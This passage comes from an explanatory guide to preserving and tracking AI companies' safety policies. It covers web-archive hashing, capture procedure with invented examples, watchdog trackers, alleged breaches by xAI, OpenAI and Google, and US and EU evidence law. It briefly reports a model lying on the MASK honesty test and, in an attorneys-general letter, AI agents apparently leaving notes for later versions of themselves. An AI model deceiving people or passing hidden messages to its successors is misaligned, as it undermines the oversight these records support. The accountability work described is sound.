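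Hashing a capture today and again next year rarely works as a check that it is unchanged. In the same 14-month experiment, Aturban, Klein and colleagues replayed each of the 16,627 captures 39 times (*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, 2023). They combined the hashes of all of a page's parts into one, leaving out the archives' banners and rewritten links. Even so, 88% of the captures produced more than one hash, and 16% produced a different hash every time.

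Most of the causes the paper describes were harmless. A US government page picked one of three banner images at random. Some archives upgraded their replay software or fetched a missing image from the live web after a reader opened the page. Perma.cc used a security service that disguised email addresses differently each time. Captures from WebCite, an archive that saved few scripts, were among the most stable, but they often looked wrong.

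If a replayed page no longer matches its old hash, that alone is therefore not evidence of tampering. It is better to hash something that stays the same:

- **The PDF.** It is a single file, and archives normally replay it without changes.
- **A local archive file.** WACZ, a newer format based on WARC, packs a page and its parts into one file. General archives don't let the public download their WARC files, so outsiders have to make their own.
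- **The raw HTML.** This often works for the main text, but some archives don't offer raw captures, and a few alter them.

The Internet Archive publishes hashes of the responses it has stored, but an intruder might be able to change those too.

*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposes keeping an archived page's hashes in other archives. After saving a page, a user calculates hashes of its HTML and some technical details, then records the hashes and the commands that produced them in a small file called a manifest. The user publishes the manifest at a web address that contains the manifest's own hash, then has several archives capture it. Anyone can later repeat the commands and compare the results with the manifest. A forger could deceive them only by altering the page in one archive and the manifests in all the others.

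A manifest is only about 2% of the size of the capture it describes. But the method checks files one at a time, so it can't confirm that a particular combination of text, images and scripts was ever online at the same time. The 2023 study describes this and similar projects as proofs of concept that have not been widely adopted.

Independent hashes would have helped in the case of Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host. In 2018, she claimed that someone had fabricated offensive posts in her old blog or in the Internet Archive's captures of it. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its captures, but readers had no outside record to check. An AI company faced with an embarrassing old policy could make a similar claim.

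Keeping full copies in several places is better still. DSHR's Blog (2017) describes LOCKSS, a system in which libraries hold many copies of the same material, compare them and repair any that differ. Its designers assumed from the start that governments and companies would try to rewrite history.

### Pages that archives miss

Archives usually can't save anything behind a login. *Caching HTTP 404 Responses Eliminates Unnecessary Archival Replay Requests* (Garg, Jayanetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a sports website whose archived page lacks the live scores because they come from a feed that requires authorisation. At an AI company, the same could happen to terms only business customers can see, or to safety documents in a portal that requires registration. A customer may be the only outsider able to save these, and should check the contract before sharing them.

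Pages that need scripts are also fragile in the long term. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) warns that because browsers change, a page may behave differently when replayed years later, even if the archive saved every file. This could easily affect a policy page with sections that open on a click.

Some archives also delete captures on request, and Perma.cc and Archive-It, a subscription service, let subscribers delete or hide their own. There may be good reasons for this, such as privacy, but a company could also ask an archive to remove old versions of its policy. Somebody with no reason to agree to such a request should therefore keep at least one copy.

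Attackers also target the archives. In October 2024, they stole 31 million users' login records from the Internet Archive and defaced its home page, as Kirchner and colleagues recount. Neither act alters an archived page, but the attack showed the danger of relying on one organisation. If an attack stops an archive from saving pages for a week, it may have no record of a policy change made that week.

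More recently, publishers have created another gap by blocking archives. According to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), publishers including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* did so because they feared that AI companies would collect training data from the archive. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, cites a count of 23 major news sites that block the Internet Archive's crawler. These blocks make AI companies harder to track, because news reports often quote policy text that a company later changes.

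The reported blocks concern news publishers, and they don't show whether AI companies' policy pages are well archived. A reader should check each page by looking up its captures, opening the latest one and requesting a new one. The latest capture needs to be opened because the archive may have saved an error message instead of the page. In one collection that Aturban and colleagues examined, a capture of the White House website contained only a message refusing access, which the archive had labelled a success.

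A website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should avoid, doesn't reliably show whether archives have captured a page. Kirchner and colleagues found that the archives they tested either didn't request the file or ignored it. A company that wants to keep archives out is more likely to block them at its server. The sign of a block would be a series of failed captures of a page that opens normally in a browser.

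### Capturing a policy page and its PDF

The following procedure takes about half an hour the first time and much less after that.

1. **Prepare the browser.** Log out of any account on the site, because a local archive file can contain login details. Write down the addresses of the page and the PDF, and the time in UTC.
2. **Save both in several archives.** The Wayback Machine, Perma.cc and Portugal's Arquivo.pt all accept requests, and three separate organisations run them. Submit the PDF separately, since saving a page doesn't necessarily save the documents it links to.
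3. **Open every capture.** Check that the important sentences are there and that the PDF is the right version.
4. **Make a local copy.** Record the page as a WACZ file with a tool such as ArchiveWeb.page, scrolling to the end and opening every collapsed section. Download the PDF directly, and take a screenshot.
5. **Hash the files.** Calculate a SHA-256 hash of the WACZ file, the PDF and the screenshot, and list the three hashes in a text file.
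6. **Timestamp the list.** Have an outside service put a trusted timestamp on the text file, and keep the proof with it.
7. **Write the notes and store everything twice.** Give one set to a person or organisation that can't be pressured in the same way. Never edit the original files, even to correct a file name inside them.

Suppose Lena Ortiz, a researcher at an invented policy group, captured Marram Labs' new framework. Her notes might look like this:

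| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Captured by | Lena Ortiz, who carried out every step herself |
| Time | 4 July 2026, 09:02 to 09:31 UTC |
| Documents | Safety framework page and linked PDF, version 2.4 |
| Wayback Machine | Page 09:04, PDF 09:06 |
| Perma.cc | Page 09:09, PDF 09:11 |
| Arquivo.pt | Page 09:15; PDF failed twice |
| Local files | WACZ, hash begins 6c02fe91; PDF, hash begins d7183ab5; screenshot, hash begins 20be4f6c |
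| Timestamp | 09:31 UTC, on the list of hashes |
| Method | Chrome with ArchiveWeb.page, logged out, office connection in Dublin; opened all four collapsed sections |
| Checks | Threshold is 65% in the page, the PDF and every successful capture; the Wayback Machine's PDF has the same hash as the local one |
| Anything odd | The page gives 30 June as the date of the update, but the PDF's properties give 29 June |

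The timestamp shows that Ortiz had these files by 09:31, but she could have written them herself. The matching PDF in the Wayback Machine is much better evidence that they came from Marram Labs' website, because the archive fetched its copy directly. Her local copy helps if the company served the archive a different page or later has the capture removed. The notes should include the failed attempts and the conflicting dates, since Ortiz may have to explain in court, years later, what she did.

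## Tracking policy changes across companies

Lena Ortiz's captures record the wording of one policy on one morning. She already knew where to look, but companies often edit their policies without warning, and about a dozen AI developers publish documents worth tracking. Several groups, called **trackers**, therefore follow many companies at once, looking for changes to documents and judging whether companies have broken their own policies. Software can detect most changes, but the judgments require people who know the documents well and have asked the company for its side.

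### Who watches what

The Midas Project, a nonprofit founded in early 2024, runs on donations and relies heavily on volunteers. Its Watchtower dashboard lists changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Its Seoul Tracker covers sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, they also promised to explain any later change of approach in public updates. When the deadline for the frameworks arrived, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of their commitments.

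The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone, assessing companies' safety practices and collecting their commitments on one page. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets quotations from twelve frameworks side by side. METR also keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with fields for each policy's publication date and last update.

Open Terms Archive records the terms and policies of online services, and its *GenAI EU* collection covers companies that offer generative AI. The Platform Governance Archive, at the University of Bremen, works closely with Open Terms Archive and studies how such policies change over the years.

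| Tracker | What it watches | How often | How it judges a change | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Changes to safety policies, and breaches of them | No stated interval; active in 2026 | Staff compare the company's conduct with its policy | Partly: readers can compare its analyses with company documents |
| Seoul Tracker | Sixteen companies' promises | Report in February 2025 | Assesses five parts of the promise | Partly, in the same way |
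| AI Lab Watch | Commitments and safety practices | By hand; last update 15 September 2025 | One researcher's opinion | Partly, in the same way |
| METR's comparison | Twelve safety frameworks | Occasionally; August 2024 to December 2025 | Records which of nine elements each contains, without grades | Yes: it quotes the frameworks, often with page numbers |
| Open Terms Archive | 56 documents from 12 AI services | Twice a day since 11 November 2025; still running | Software records edits; contributors can write memos on them | Yes: the recorded texts are public |
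| Platform Governance Archive | Policies of platforms and AI services | Continuing, with Open Terms Archive | Researchers write short briefings | Yes: it offers its datasets |

The date of AI Lab Watch's update comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published ten months after that update. The site was useful while it was maintained, but it is not a reliable source for current policies. METR's comparison is also becoming outdated. It lists Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause in version 3.0, two months after METR's last revision. The comparison is still good evidence of what the policies contained in December 2025.

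Open Terms Archive and the Platform Governance Archive are the easiest to check, because a reader can compare the old and new texts without relying on anyone's description. But they are not fully independent, because the Platform Governance Archive reuses data from Open Terms Archive's GenAI EU collection, so an error in one could easily appear in both. The collection runs from a server in Bremen and records what companies show visitors in the European Union, which may differ from the American version. It focuses on how companies regulate the use of their products, so a reader should check whether it includes a particular safety framework before relying on it.

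### From a fetched page to a published finding

Fetching 56 documents twice a day produces about 41,000 copies a year. That is too many to read, so software has to discard the unchanged copies. Suppose a tracker was monitoring Marram Labs, the fictional developer whose new framework Ortiz captured on 4 July.

The software first **fetches** the framework's web page and PDF and saves both exactly as they arrive, so that staff can repeat any later step that goes wrong. It has to recognise failed fetches, or it might treat a cookie notice or an error message as the page and report that Marram Labs had deleted its framework. At 112 fetches a day, a 1% failure rate would cause about one such false alarm daily. A sudden drop in length is a good warning sign that a fetch has failed.

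Next, the software removes everything on the page except the policy, such as menus, banners and links to recent news. Someone usually has to specify which part of the page contains the policy. A site redesign can break that instruction, and the tracker then stops recording the policy until someone repairs it. Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help restore such documents. Removing too much is worse because nothing visibly fails. A version number or a footnote with an exception may sit outside the main text, and the tracker would then never report a change to it.

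The software then **compares** the remaining text with the last good copy, word by word. A paragraph that has moved will appear as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, so the software should search the new version for deleted text before reporting that it has gone. For Marram Labs, the comparison might find four differences:

| Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 | Classification |
|---|---|---|
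| "outside testers" | "external testers" | Cosmetic |
| "a score of 60% or more" | "a score of 65% or more" | Weaker, material |
| "evaluators will repeat the test after each major update" | "evaluators may repeat the test after each major update" | Weaker, material |
| Section on staff training on page 9 | Same section on page 4 | Cosmetic |

The tracker has to discard cosmetic edits, or subscribers will stop opening its alerts. It shouldn't filter by size, because the largest difference here is the moved section, while the two important edits change one number and one word. A safer filter ignores spacing, punctuation and moved text, but always keeps changes to numbers, dates, negatives and words such as "must", "will" and "may". Someone should still check the discarded edits occasionally, because the document could define "outside" and "external" differently elsewhere.

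People then **classify** the remaining edits as stricter, weaker or unclear, and decide whether each could affect what the company does. Software can draft this classification, but automated summaries can seem more informative than they are. ConductAtlas, a commercial service, advertises daily monitoring of more than 352 platforms. ConductAtlas' *Safety Evaluation Disclosure*, an entry on the model card for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, is labelled "medium severity", "low confidence" and "inferred from context". Its summary contains little beyond the fact that the card mentions safety evaluations. The confidence label is accurate, but a customer who filters alerts by severity may never notice it. The service can also list a document without having analysed it. ConductAtlas' *xAI Safety Policy* reported past changes to the policy but had not yet indexed any of its provisions.

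Before publishing, the tracker should ask the company a question that has a factual answer. For example, it could ask Marram Labs which version of the policy applied to the model released on 10 June, because that model's score lay between the old and new thresholds. Asking why the company weakened its policy is less useful because it invites a statement about how seriously the company takes safety. The tracker should set a reasonable deadline and report if the company doesn't answer.

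Finally, the tracker publishes both versions of the policy, with the fetch times, hashes, links to independent captures and the company's reply. It should keep its interpretation separate from the policy text, so that a reader who disagrees with the word "weaker" can see which change it refers to. Any later correction should be a separate, dated entry.

### How companies announce their changes

Comparing two versions of a policy doesn't show whether the company told anyone about the change. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (April 2026) proposes sorting updates by timing, channel and choice. For timing, it distinguishes at least 30 days' notice, less than 30 days' notice, and no notice. The channels are a public announcement, an in-app message, an email, the policy document alone, or none. Choice means whether users could consent,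 opt out or take some other action.

The study applied the scheme to YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, mainly to changes in the United States between August and December 2025. Of the 14 updates it lists, four had at least 30 days' notice, three had less, and seven had none. These counts correct one error in the study, which puts a YouTube change in the 30-day column although the company announced it only 15 days ahead.

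Long notice did not always come with an opt-out. Facebook announced 70 days in advance, by press release, email and app message, that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising, but it did not let them opt out. LinkedIn let members opt out of having their data used to train AI, but the study found no notice of that change, even in the policy document. Only one other update on the list, also from LinkedIn, came with an opt-out.

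The counts don't measure how often platforms give notice, because the researchers chose examples that varied in timing, channel and choice. They also relied on news reports and user forums to find announcements, so they could have missed emails that nobody mentioned in public. They suggest keeping test accounts on each platform to collect such messages directly.

To cover safety frameworks, the scheme would need to divide "no advance notice" into same-day publication and late publication, such as Marram Labs' 29-day delay, because California allows companies to publish a change after it takes effect. The public also can't opt out of a company's safety framework, so a better test of choice would be whether outsiders could object before the company used the new rule.

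### Three alleged breaches

To show a breach, a tracker must establish what the rule required and what the company did. In three cases that Watchtower covered in 2025 and 2026, outsiders could see very different amounts of this evidence.

The xAI case is the clearest. In August 2025, the company published a framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe to be true. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The Information reported that AI Lab Watch had found the conflict, which was visible in xAI's own documents. Stein-Perlman accused the company of trying to act "quietly".

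According to Gallagher, xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. She objects that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks by themselves. xAI might have a better defence in the framework's introduction, quoted in METR's comparison, which describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". If that wording covers the honesty limit, xAI may not have broken a firm promise, but then it had committed to very little by setting the limit.

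xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she must mean dishonesty, since she places it just below the limit. Being so close to the limit doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the test. It does make the number of runs important, and a test plan fixed in advance would have stated it.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is mainly about whether OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment even for a model that can't work independently for long periods. The Midas Project alleged that releasing the model without those safeguards violated California's Senate Bill 53.

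OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said that the model had completed its full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that result. But OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

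OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* partly supports each side. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, so treating it as High was apparently a precaution. But OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and someone who read only the introduction would probably assume that everything the framework required was in place. Gallagher points out that OpenAI conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

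More testing of the model would not settle what the framework meant. An internal ruling on the wording, with a trusted timestamp from before the release decision, would at least show that OpenAI had not invented its interpretation to answer critics, though The Midas Project could still argue that the interpretation was wrong.

Outsiders can't establish what evaluations Google ran for its 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models work on a problem for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning. Google promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or "a material increase in performance".

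When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a second question, Google said that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that users had been using it for seven days before Google published its evaluation.

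Gallagher overstates the improvement by comparing the 84.6% with the 31.1% that Gemini 3 Pro scored in its ordinary mode. The previous version of Deep Think had scored 45.1%, at about 100 times the cost of the ordinary mode, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Deep Think's score therefore rose by 39.5 percentage points between versions, not 53.5, though that increase still seems material.

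Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) supports part of the company's reply, since it describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model. But the card dates from November, so it can't show which model the February version used. In the passage Gallagher quotes, Google promises to run evaluations but not to publish them. If Google finished its additional tests before launch, it may have kept that promise. Dated test records that identify the exact model build would make this possible to check in a few minutes.

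### The July 2026 review of nine companies

Some groups judge each company's safety practices as a whole. One such review is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. New England Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) recounts July 2026 coverage of the index's fourth edition on *Here & Now*, a public radio programme from NPR and the Boston station WBUR.

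Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Average score | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
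|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The radio summary said companies had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols. For Anthropic, at least, "quietly" is wrong, because it published its new policy and senior staff explained the decision in public.

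The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More cautious companies may be more willing to answer, but the method also favours companies that answer, because their answers add to the evidence and taking part is itself one of the indicators. xAI had always answered before, but did not respond this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

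A change in grade is also weak evidence of a change in policy. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but this edition added a reviewer and two indicators, on major incidents and military use. The published grading sheets are more useful for finding a particular policy edit because they set out the evidence for each company.

In a two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers decide which safeguards to add. The objection is reasonable for some of the safeguards, but Mistral could still publish a safety framework, and the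 reviewers marked it down for not having one.

### Policy changes that show only in a model's answers

A company can also change what its model refuses to discuss without editing any public document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system for detecting such changes. It uses 3,121 texts from Wikipedia about 421 social issues, such as gun policy. On a biweekly schedule, the system asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat the texts, and records refusals. It also submits the texts to the filter OpenAI offers for detecting harmful content. Because the texts stay the same, a change in refusals suggests that the company has changed something.

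Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. The system confirmed one announced change, that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1, and detected several unannounced ones. GPT-4.1's refusals of texts about Israel rose substantially in August 2025. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue those who mail the drugs.

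These changes don't prove that anyone at OpenAI adopted a new policy. A software update could have the same effect, and Dai and colleagues offer the results as leads for further investigation. Chance could also explain the changes. The 52 categories average about 60 texts each, so two or three extra refusals can look like a sharp rise. With four systems, each round also has 208 combinations of category and system, and a few will probably jump by chance. An investigator should repeat the requests several times before asking the company about the changes. Anyone can do this because the researchers published their texts and code.

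A similar test could reveal whether a developer had loosened its safeguards on requests for help with hacking, for example. Outsiders would have to use fairly mild requests, because a company might block an account that repeatedly sent dangerous ones. The results would show how the safeguards behaved, but not which threshold the company had applied or who had approved the change.

### How far to trust a tracker

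Most of these trackers are small. AI Lab Watch depended on one person and ended its coverage within weeks of its discovery about xAI. The Midas Project needs donations, and a determined company can make its work expensive. The notes for a Future of Life Institute podcast mention subpoenas that OpenAI served on nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project. A university archive has steadier support, though research grants also end. A commercial service can pay its staff from subscriptions, but it also has a reason to make routine edits sound urgent.

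Advocacy can affect which cases a tracker chooses and how it reads an ambiguous rule. When the Midas Project launched, it said it would use public advocacy to push companies towards stronger rules, and its first campaign targeted the coding company Cognition. Advocacy doesn't make its findings wrong, and people without a cause seldom read safety frameworks this closely. Readers can judge a tracker's fairness by checking whether it quotes the rule in full, prints the company's reply and also reports edits that make a policy stricter. Journalists who repeat an allegation need to take the same care. Fortune revised Nolan's article the day it appeared, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

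Trackers that agree can be less independent than they appear. The Future of Life Institute's index uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research and draws on evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks. The founder of the advocacy group Encode sits on the index's panel, and Encode's general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its framework in the Codex dispute. Three organisations may therefore repeat a conclusion based on one person's reading of one document. Tracing the claim to the policy text is better than counting the groups that support it.

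Trackers also miss changes when they monitor the wrong address. If Marram Labs posted version 2.4 as a new PDF and left version 2.3 online, software monitoring the old file would report no change. A tracker should also monitor the page that links to the policies, the company's news page and its new system cards. OpenAI, for example, explained its reading of the Codex rule in a system card.

A tracker can't reveal decisions made inside a company, including when OpenAI settled on its interpretation or which tests Google ran before launching Deep Think. Outside auditors might be able to find these things out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire some by 31 December. A tracker could give those auditors a dated list of policy edits and unanswered questions to help them decide which internal records to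 request first.

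## Using records and web captures in court

If a tracker's evidence is used in a lawsuit, the other side can object to each document before the jury sees it. A US court asks whether a record is what the party offering it says it is (**authenticity**) and, separately, whether that party may use it to prove that its contents are true. Sometimes the judge can take **judicial notice** of a fact, accepting it without witnesses because nobody could reasonably dispute it.

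A record can be authentic without being accurate, and the two are easy to confuse. Release decision RD-15 at Marram Labs, the invented developer, is a genuine record, but it lists the score as 54% when the true figure was 60.5%. Hashes, timestamps and witnesses to a log help a great deal in showing that a record is authentic, but hardly at all in showing that its contents are true.

The rules described here are mostly the Federal Rules of Evidence, which apply in federal courts. Most of the recent suits against AI companies are in state courts. Many states have similar rules, but the details differ, so anyone preparing a case needs to check the rules that apply in their court.

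### Getting a document before the jury

Documents are fairly easy to authenticate. *What Every Judge and Lawyer Needs to Know About Electronic Evidence* (2015) explains that the judge decides only whether a reasonable juror could find the document genuine, and the jury makes the final decision. For a web page, a witness normally testifies that she typed in the address at a stated time and read the page, and that she recognises the exhibit as an accurate copy.

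Lena Ortiz, the fictional researcher who captured Marram Labs' framework on 4 July, could testify to all of this because she did every step herself. A court may demand more proof from a witness who has both the technical skill and a motive to alter the page. Staff at advocacy groups should expect this objection, and a matching copy in an independent archive is a good answer to it.

**Hearsay** is a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude it, with many exceptions, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. A document can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. If a state offers Marram Labs' framework to show that the company promised a 60% threshold, the state only has to prove that the company made the promise. If the state offers the 54% score to show that the company published a false number,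 it isn't claiming that the number is true.

A party can also use an opponent's own statements against that opponent as evidence that the statements are true. California could therefore use Marram Labs' correction, CR-4, to prove that the real score was 60.5%. Marram Labs can't use its own records this way, so it needs an exception to the hearsay rule if it wants RD-15 to prove that staff checked the safeguards before release.

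### How courts treat archived pages

Federal courts disagree about whether a judge can take judicial notice of a page in the Wayback Machine. The leading case against doing so is *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

Davie Shoring bid $177,500 for a housing module at an online auction and then refused to pay. It argued the auction's terms limited damages to 20% of the bid, or $35,500. To prove the terms, it offered a printout and a Wayback Machine capture. The trial judge accepted both, but the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision.

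The printout failed as evidence because the witness worked for the auctioneer, while another company, Proxibid, ran the page with the terms. She had looked for the terms on Proxibid's site to answer a subpoena, and had needed a colleague's help to find them. She could confirm only that she had found this text on the internet. No witness had vouched for the capture. The court did not find that the capture was wrong, but held that a private archive's accuracy can reasonably be questioned.

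The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had already taken a similar approach in *Specht v. Google* (2014), a trademark dispute over the name Android. It accepted the trial court's decision to require a witness with personal knowledge of the archive's reliability.

Trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, have often been more relaxed. *Old websites seldom die*, Peplinski's guide for Michigan lawyers, cites 15 decisions in favour of judicial notice, eight of them from federal trial courts in California and Nevada. The list is a selection of favourable cases, so it doesn't show how often those courts refuse.

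Peplinski argues that a crawler makes no decisions and cannot alter what it captures. This describes the stored file reasonably well, but not the replayed page a judge usually sees, which can combine material captured on different dates or run a script the publisher planted. The Fifth Circuit's caution therefore seems justified, even though the court didn't discuss these problems in its opinion.

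It is safer not to depend on judicial notice. Peplinski recommends first asking the other side to agree that the capture is accurate. If it won't, a lawyer can send a formal request for admission or question a company representative under oath. An AI developer has little to gain by disputing the wording of its own policy. If a party refuses an admission without good reason, a federal court can make it pay the cost of proving the point.

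### The Internet Archive's affidavit

If the company still disputes the capture, the Internet Archive will supply a standard affidavit for a fee. In it, an employee explains how crawlers save pages and how to read the date in a capture's address, and swears that the attached printouts are true copies of the Archive's records. The employee also states that the date applies to the HTML file and may not apply to images on the page.

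This covers the step from the Archive's stored file to the printout, which is what the Weinhoffer capture lacked. It leaves several other questions open:

- whether the website sent the crawler the same page as it sent to ordinary visitors
- whether text loaded by a script dates from the same time as the HTML
- how long the page stayed online before and after the capture
- who controlled the website

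The employee also doesn't vouch for anything written on the page. A lawyer should ask for the affidavit to cover both the policy's PDF and the page that links to it.

### A developer's own records

A company that offers its own log as evidence in its favour will usually rely on the **business-records exception** in Rule 803(6). Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The company must have kept it as part of a regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. Someone who understands the record-keeping system must testify that these conditions were met or certify it in writing. The opponent can still keep the record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

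RD-15 should qualify as a business record because Marram Labs makes an entry for every release, and the secretary entered this one 12 minutes after the decision. The case for admitting a memo written after the company expects a lawsuit is much weaker. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a train driver's account of a crossing accident as a business record because the railway had taken it mainly for litigation rather than for running trains. An opponent could make the same argument against a developer that fills in its decision log at the end of the quarter, when a regulator is already asking questions.

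The exception doesn't automatically cover outsiders' statements inside a record. The report on Marram 2 is the outside testers' record, so Marram Labs would need one of them to testify or certify it before using it to prove that the answer key was wrong. If the company only wants to show that its managers received the report on 25 March, the company's own records are enough, because it doesn't matter whether the report is true.

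Three provisions of Rule 902 let a party prove that a record is authentic with a written certificate instead of a witness. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains the two that took effect in December 2017.

| Rule | What someone certifies | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 902(11) | The record meets the conditions for a business record | RD-15 | Whether the jury should believe it |
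| 902(13) | An electronic process produced the record and gives accurate results | The software's check that a signed state of the log from 13 March includes RD-15 | Whether RD-15 was true |
| 902(14) | A copy matches the original data | A copy of the drive holding the model's saved answers | Whether anyone changed the drive before the copying |

The party using a certificate must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record. The certificate must set out the signer's qualifications and the steps they followed, just as testimony would, so a bare statement that the log is tamper-evident is not enough. Joseph stresses that a certificate under 902(13) establishes only authenticity, so a hearsay objection can still succeed. He suggests combining it with a 902(11) certificate, for instance when offering a page from the Wayback Machine.

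Certificates under Rule 902(14) normally rely on hashes. If the hashes of the copy and the original match, the copy is an exact duplicate of the file that the technician hashed. But if the technician first hashed Marram Labs' test results in November, after a lawsuit began, the match does not show what the file contained in March. A matching hash with a trusted timestamp from March would show that the file has not changed since then, though the results could still be wrong, for example because the evaluator used the wrong answer key.

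### The duty to preserve evidence

A company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, possibly months before anyone files one. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI about the July break-in at Hugging Face. They listed eleven kinds of material to preserve, including policies for safe evaluations, staff complaints about safeguards, and notes that AI agents had apparently left for later versions of themselves. They warned that failing to preserve this material could lead to sanctions for **spoliation**, the loss or destruction of evidence.

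A company that receives such a letter should switch off automatic deletion wherever relevant records might be. At an AI developer, this includes chat channels, temporary test machines and outside evaluators' systems. The attorneys general quoted a news report that OpenAI's evaluations produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up, so preserving everything may be expensive. But if a developer waits to sort the important logs from the rest, the temporary machines may erase them first.

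In federal civil cases, Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for lost electronic records. It applies if a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting that side present evidence about the loss. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The judge can then tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party. State courts have their own versions of this rule. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

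A tamper-evident log can show that a record was lost but not why. Copies held elsewhere protect an honest company, since the federal rule imposes no penalty if the lost record can be replaced. Overwriting can also count as a loss. If someone at Marram Labs changed the score in RD-15 after a lawsuit became likely, and no copy of the old entry survived, the company would find it difficult to prove that it was correcting an error.

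### Qualified timestamps in the European Union

Trusted timestamps have a stronger legal position in the EU. Under its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a **qualified timestamp** comes from a provider that a national authority has approved and listed. Courts must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since, unless the party disputing this proves otherwise. Every member state must recognize a qualified timestamp issued in another. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it isn't qualified, but the party relying on it doesn't get this presumption.

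A 2024 EU amendment created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in a "qualified electronic ledger", which could suit a decision log. The US federal rules of evidence have no equivalent, so a party there would need a certificate or an expert to explain the timestamp. For a developer operating in both places, a qualified provider is the sensible choice, because the same timestamp can be used as evidence in either. The presumption doesn't cover who wrote the document or whether it is accurate.

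### California's ban on false safety statements

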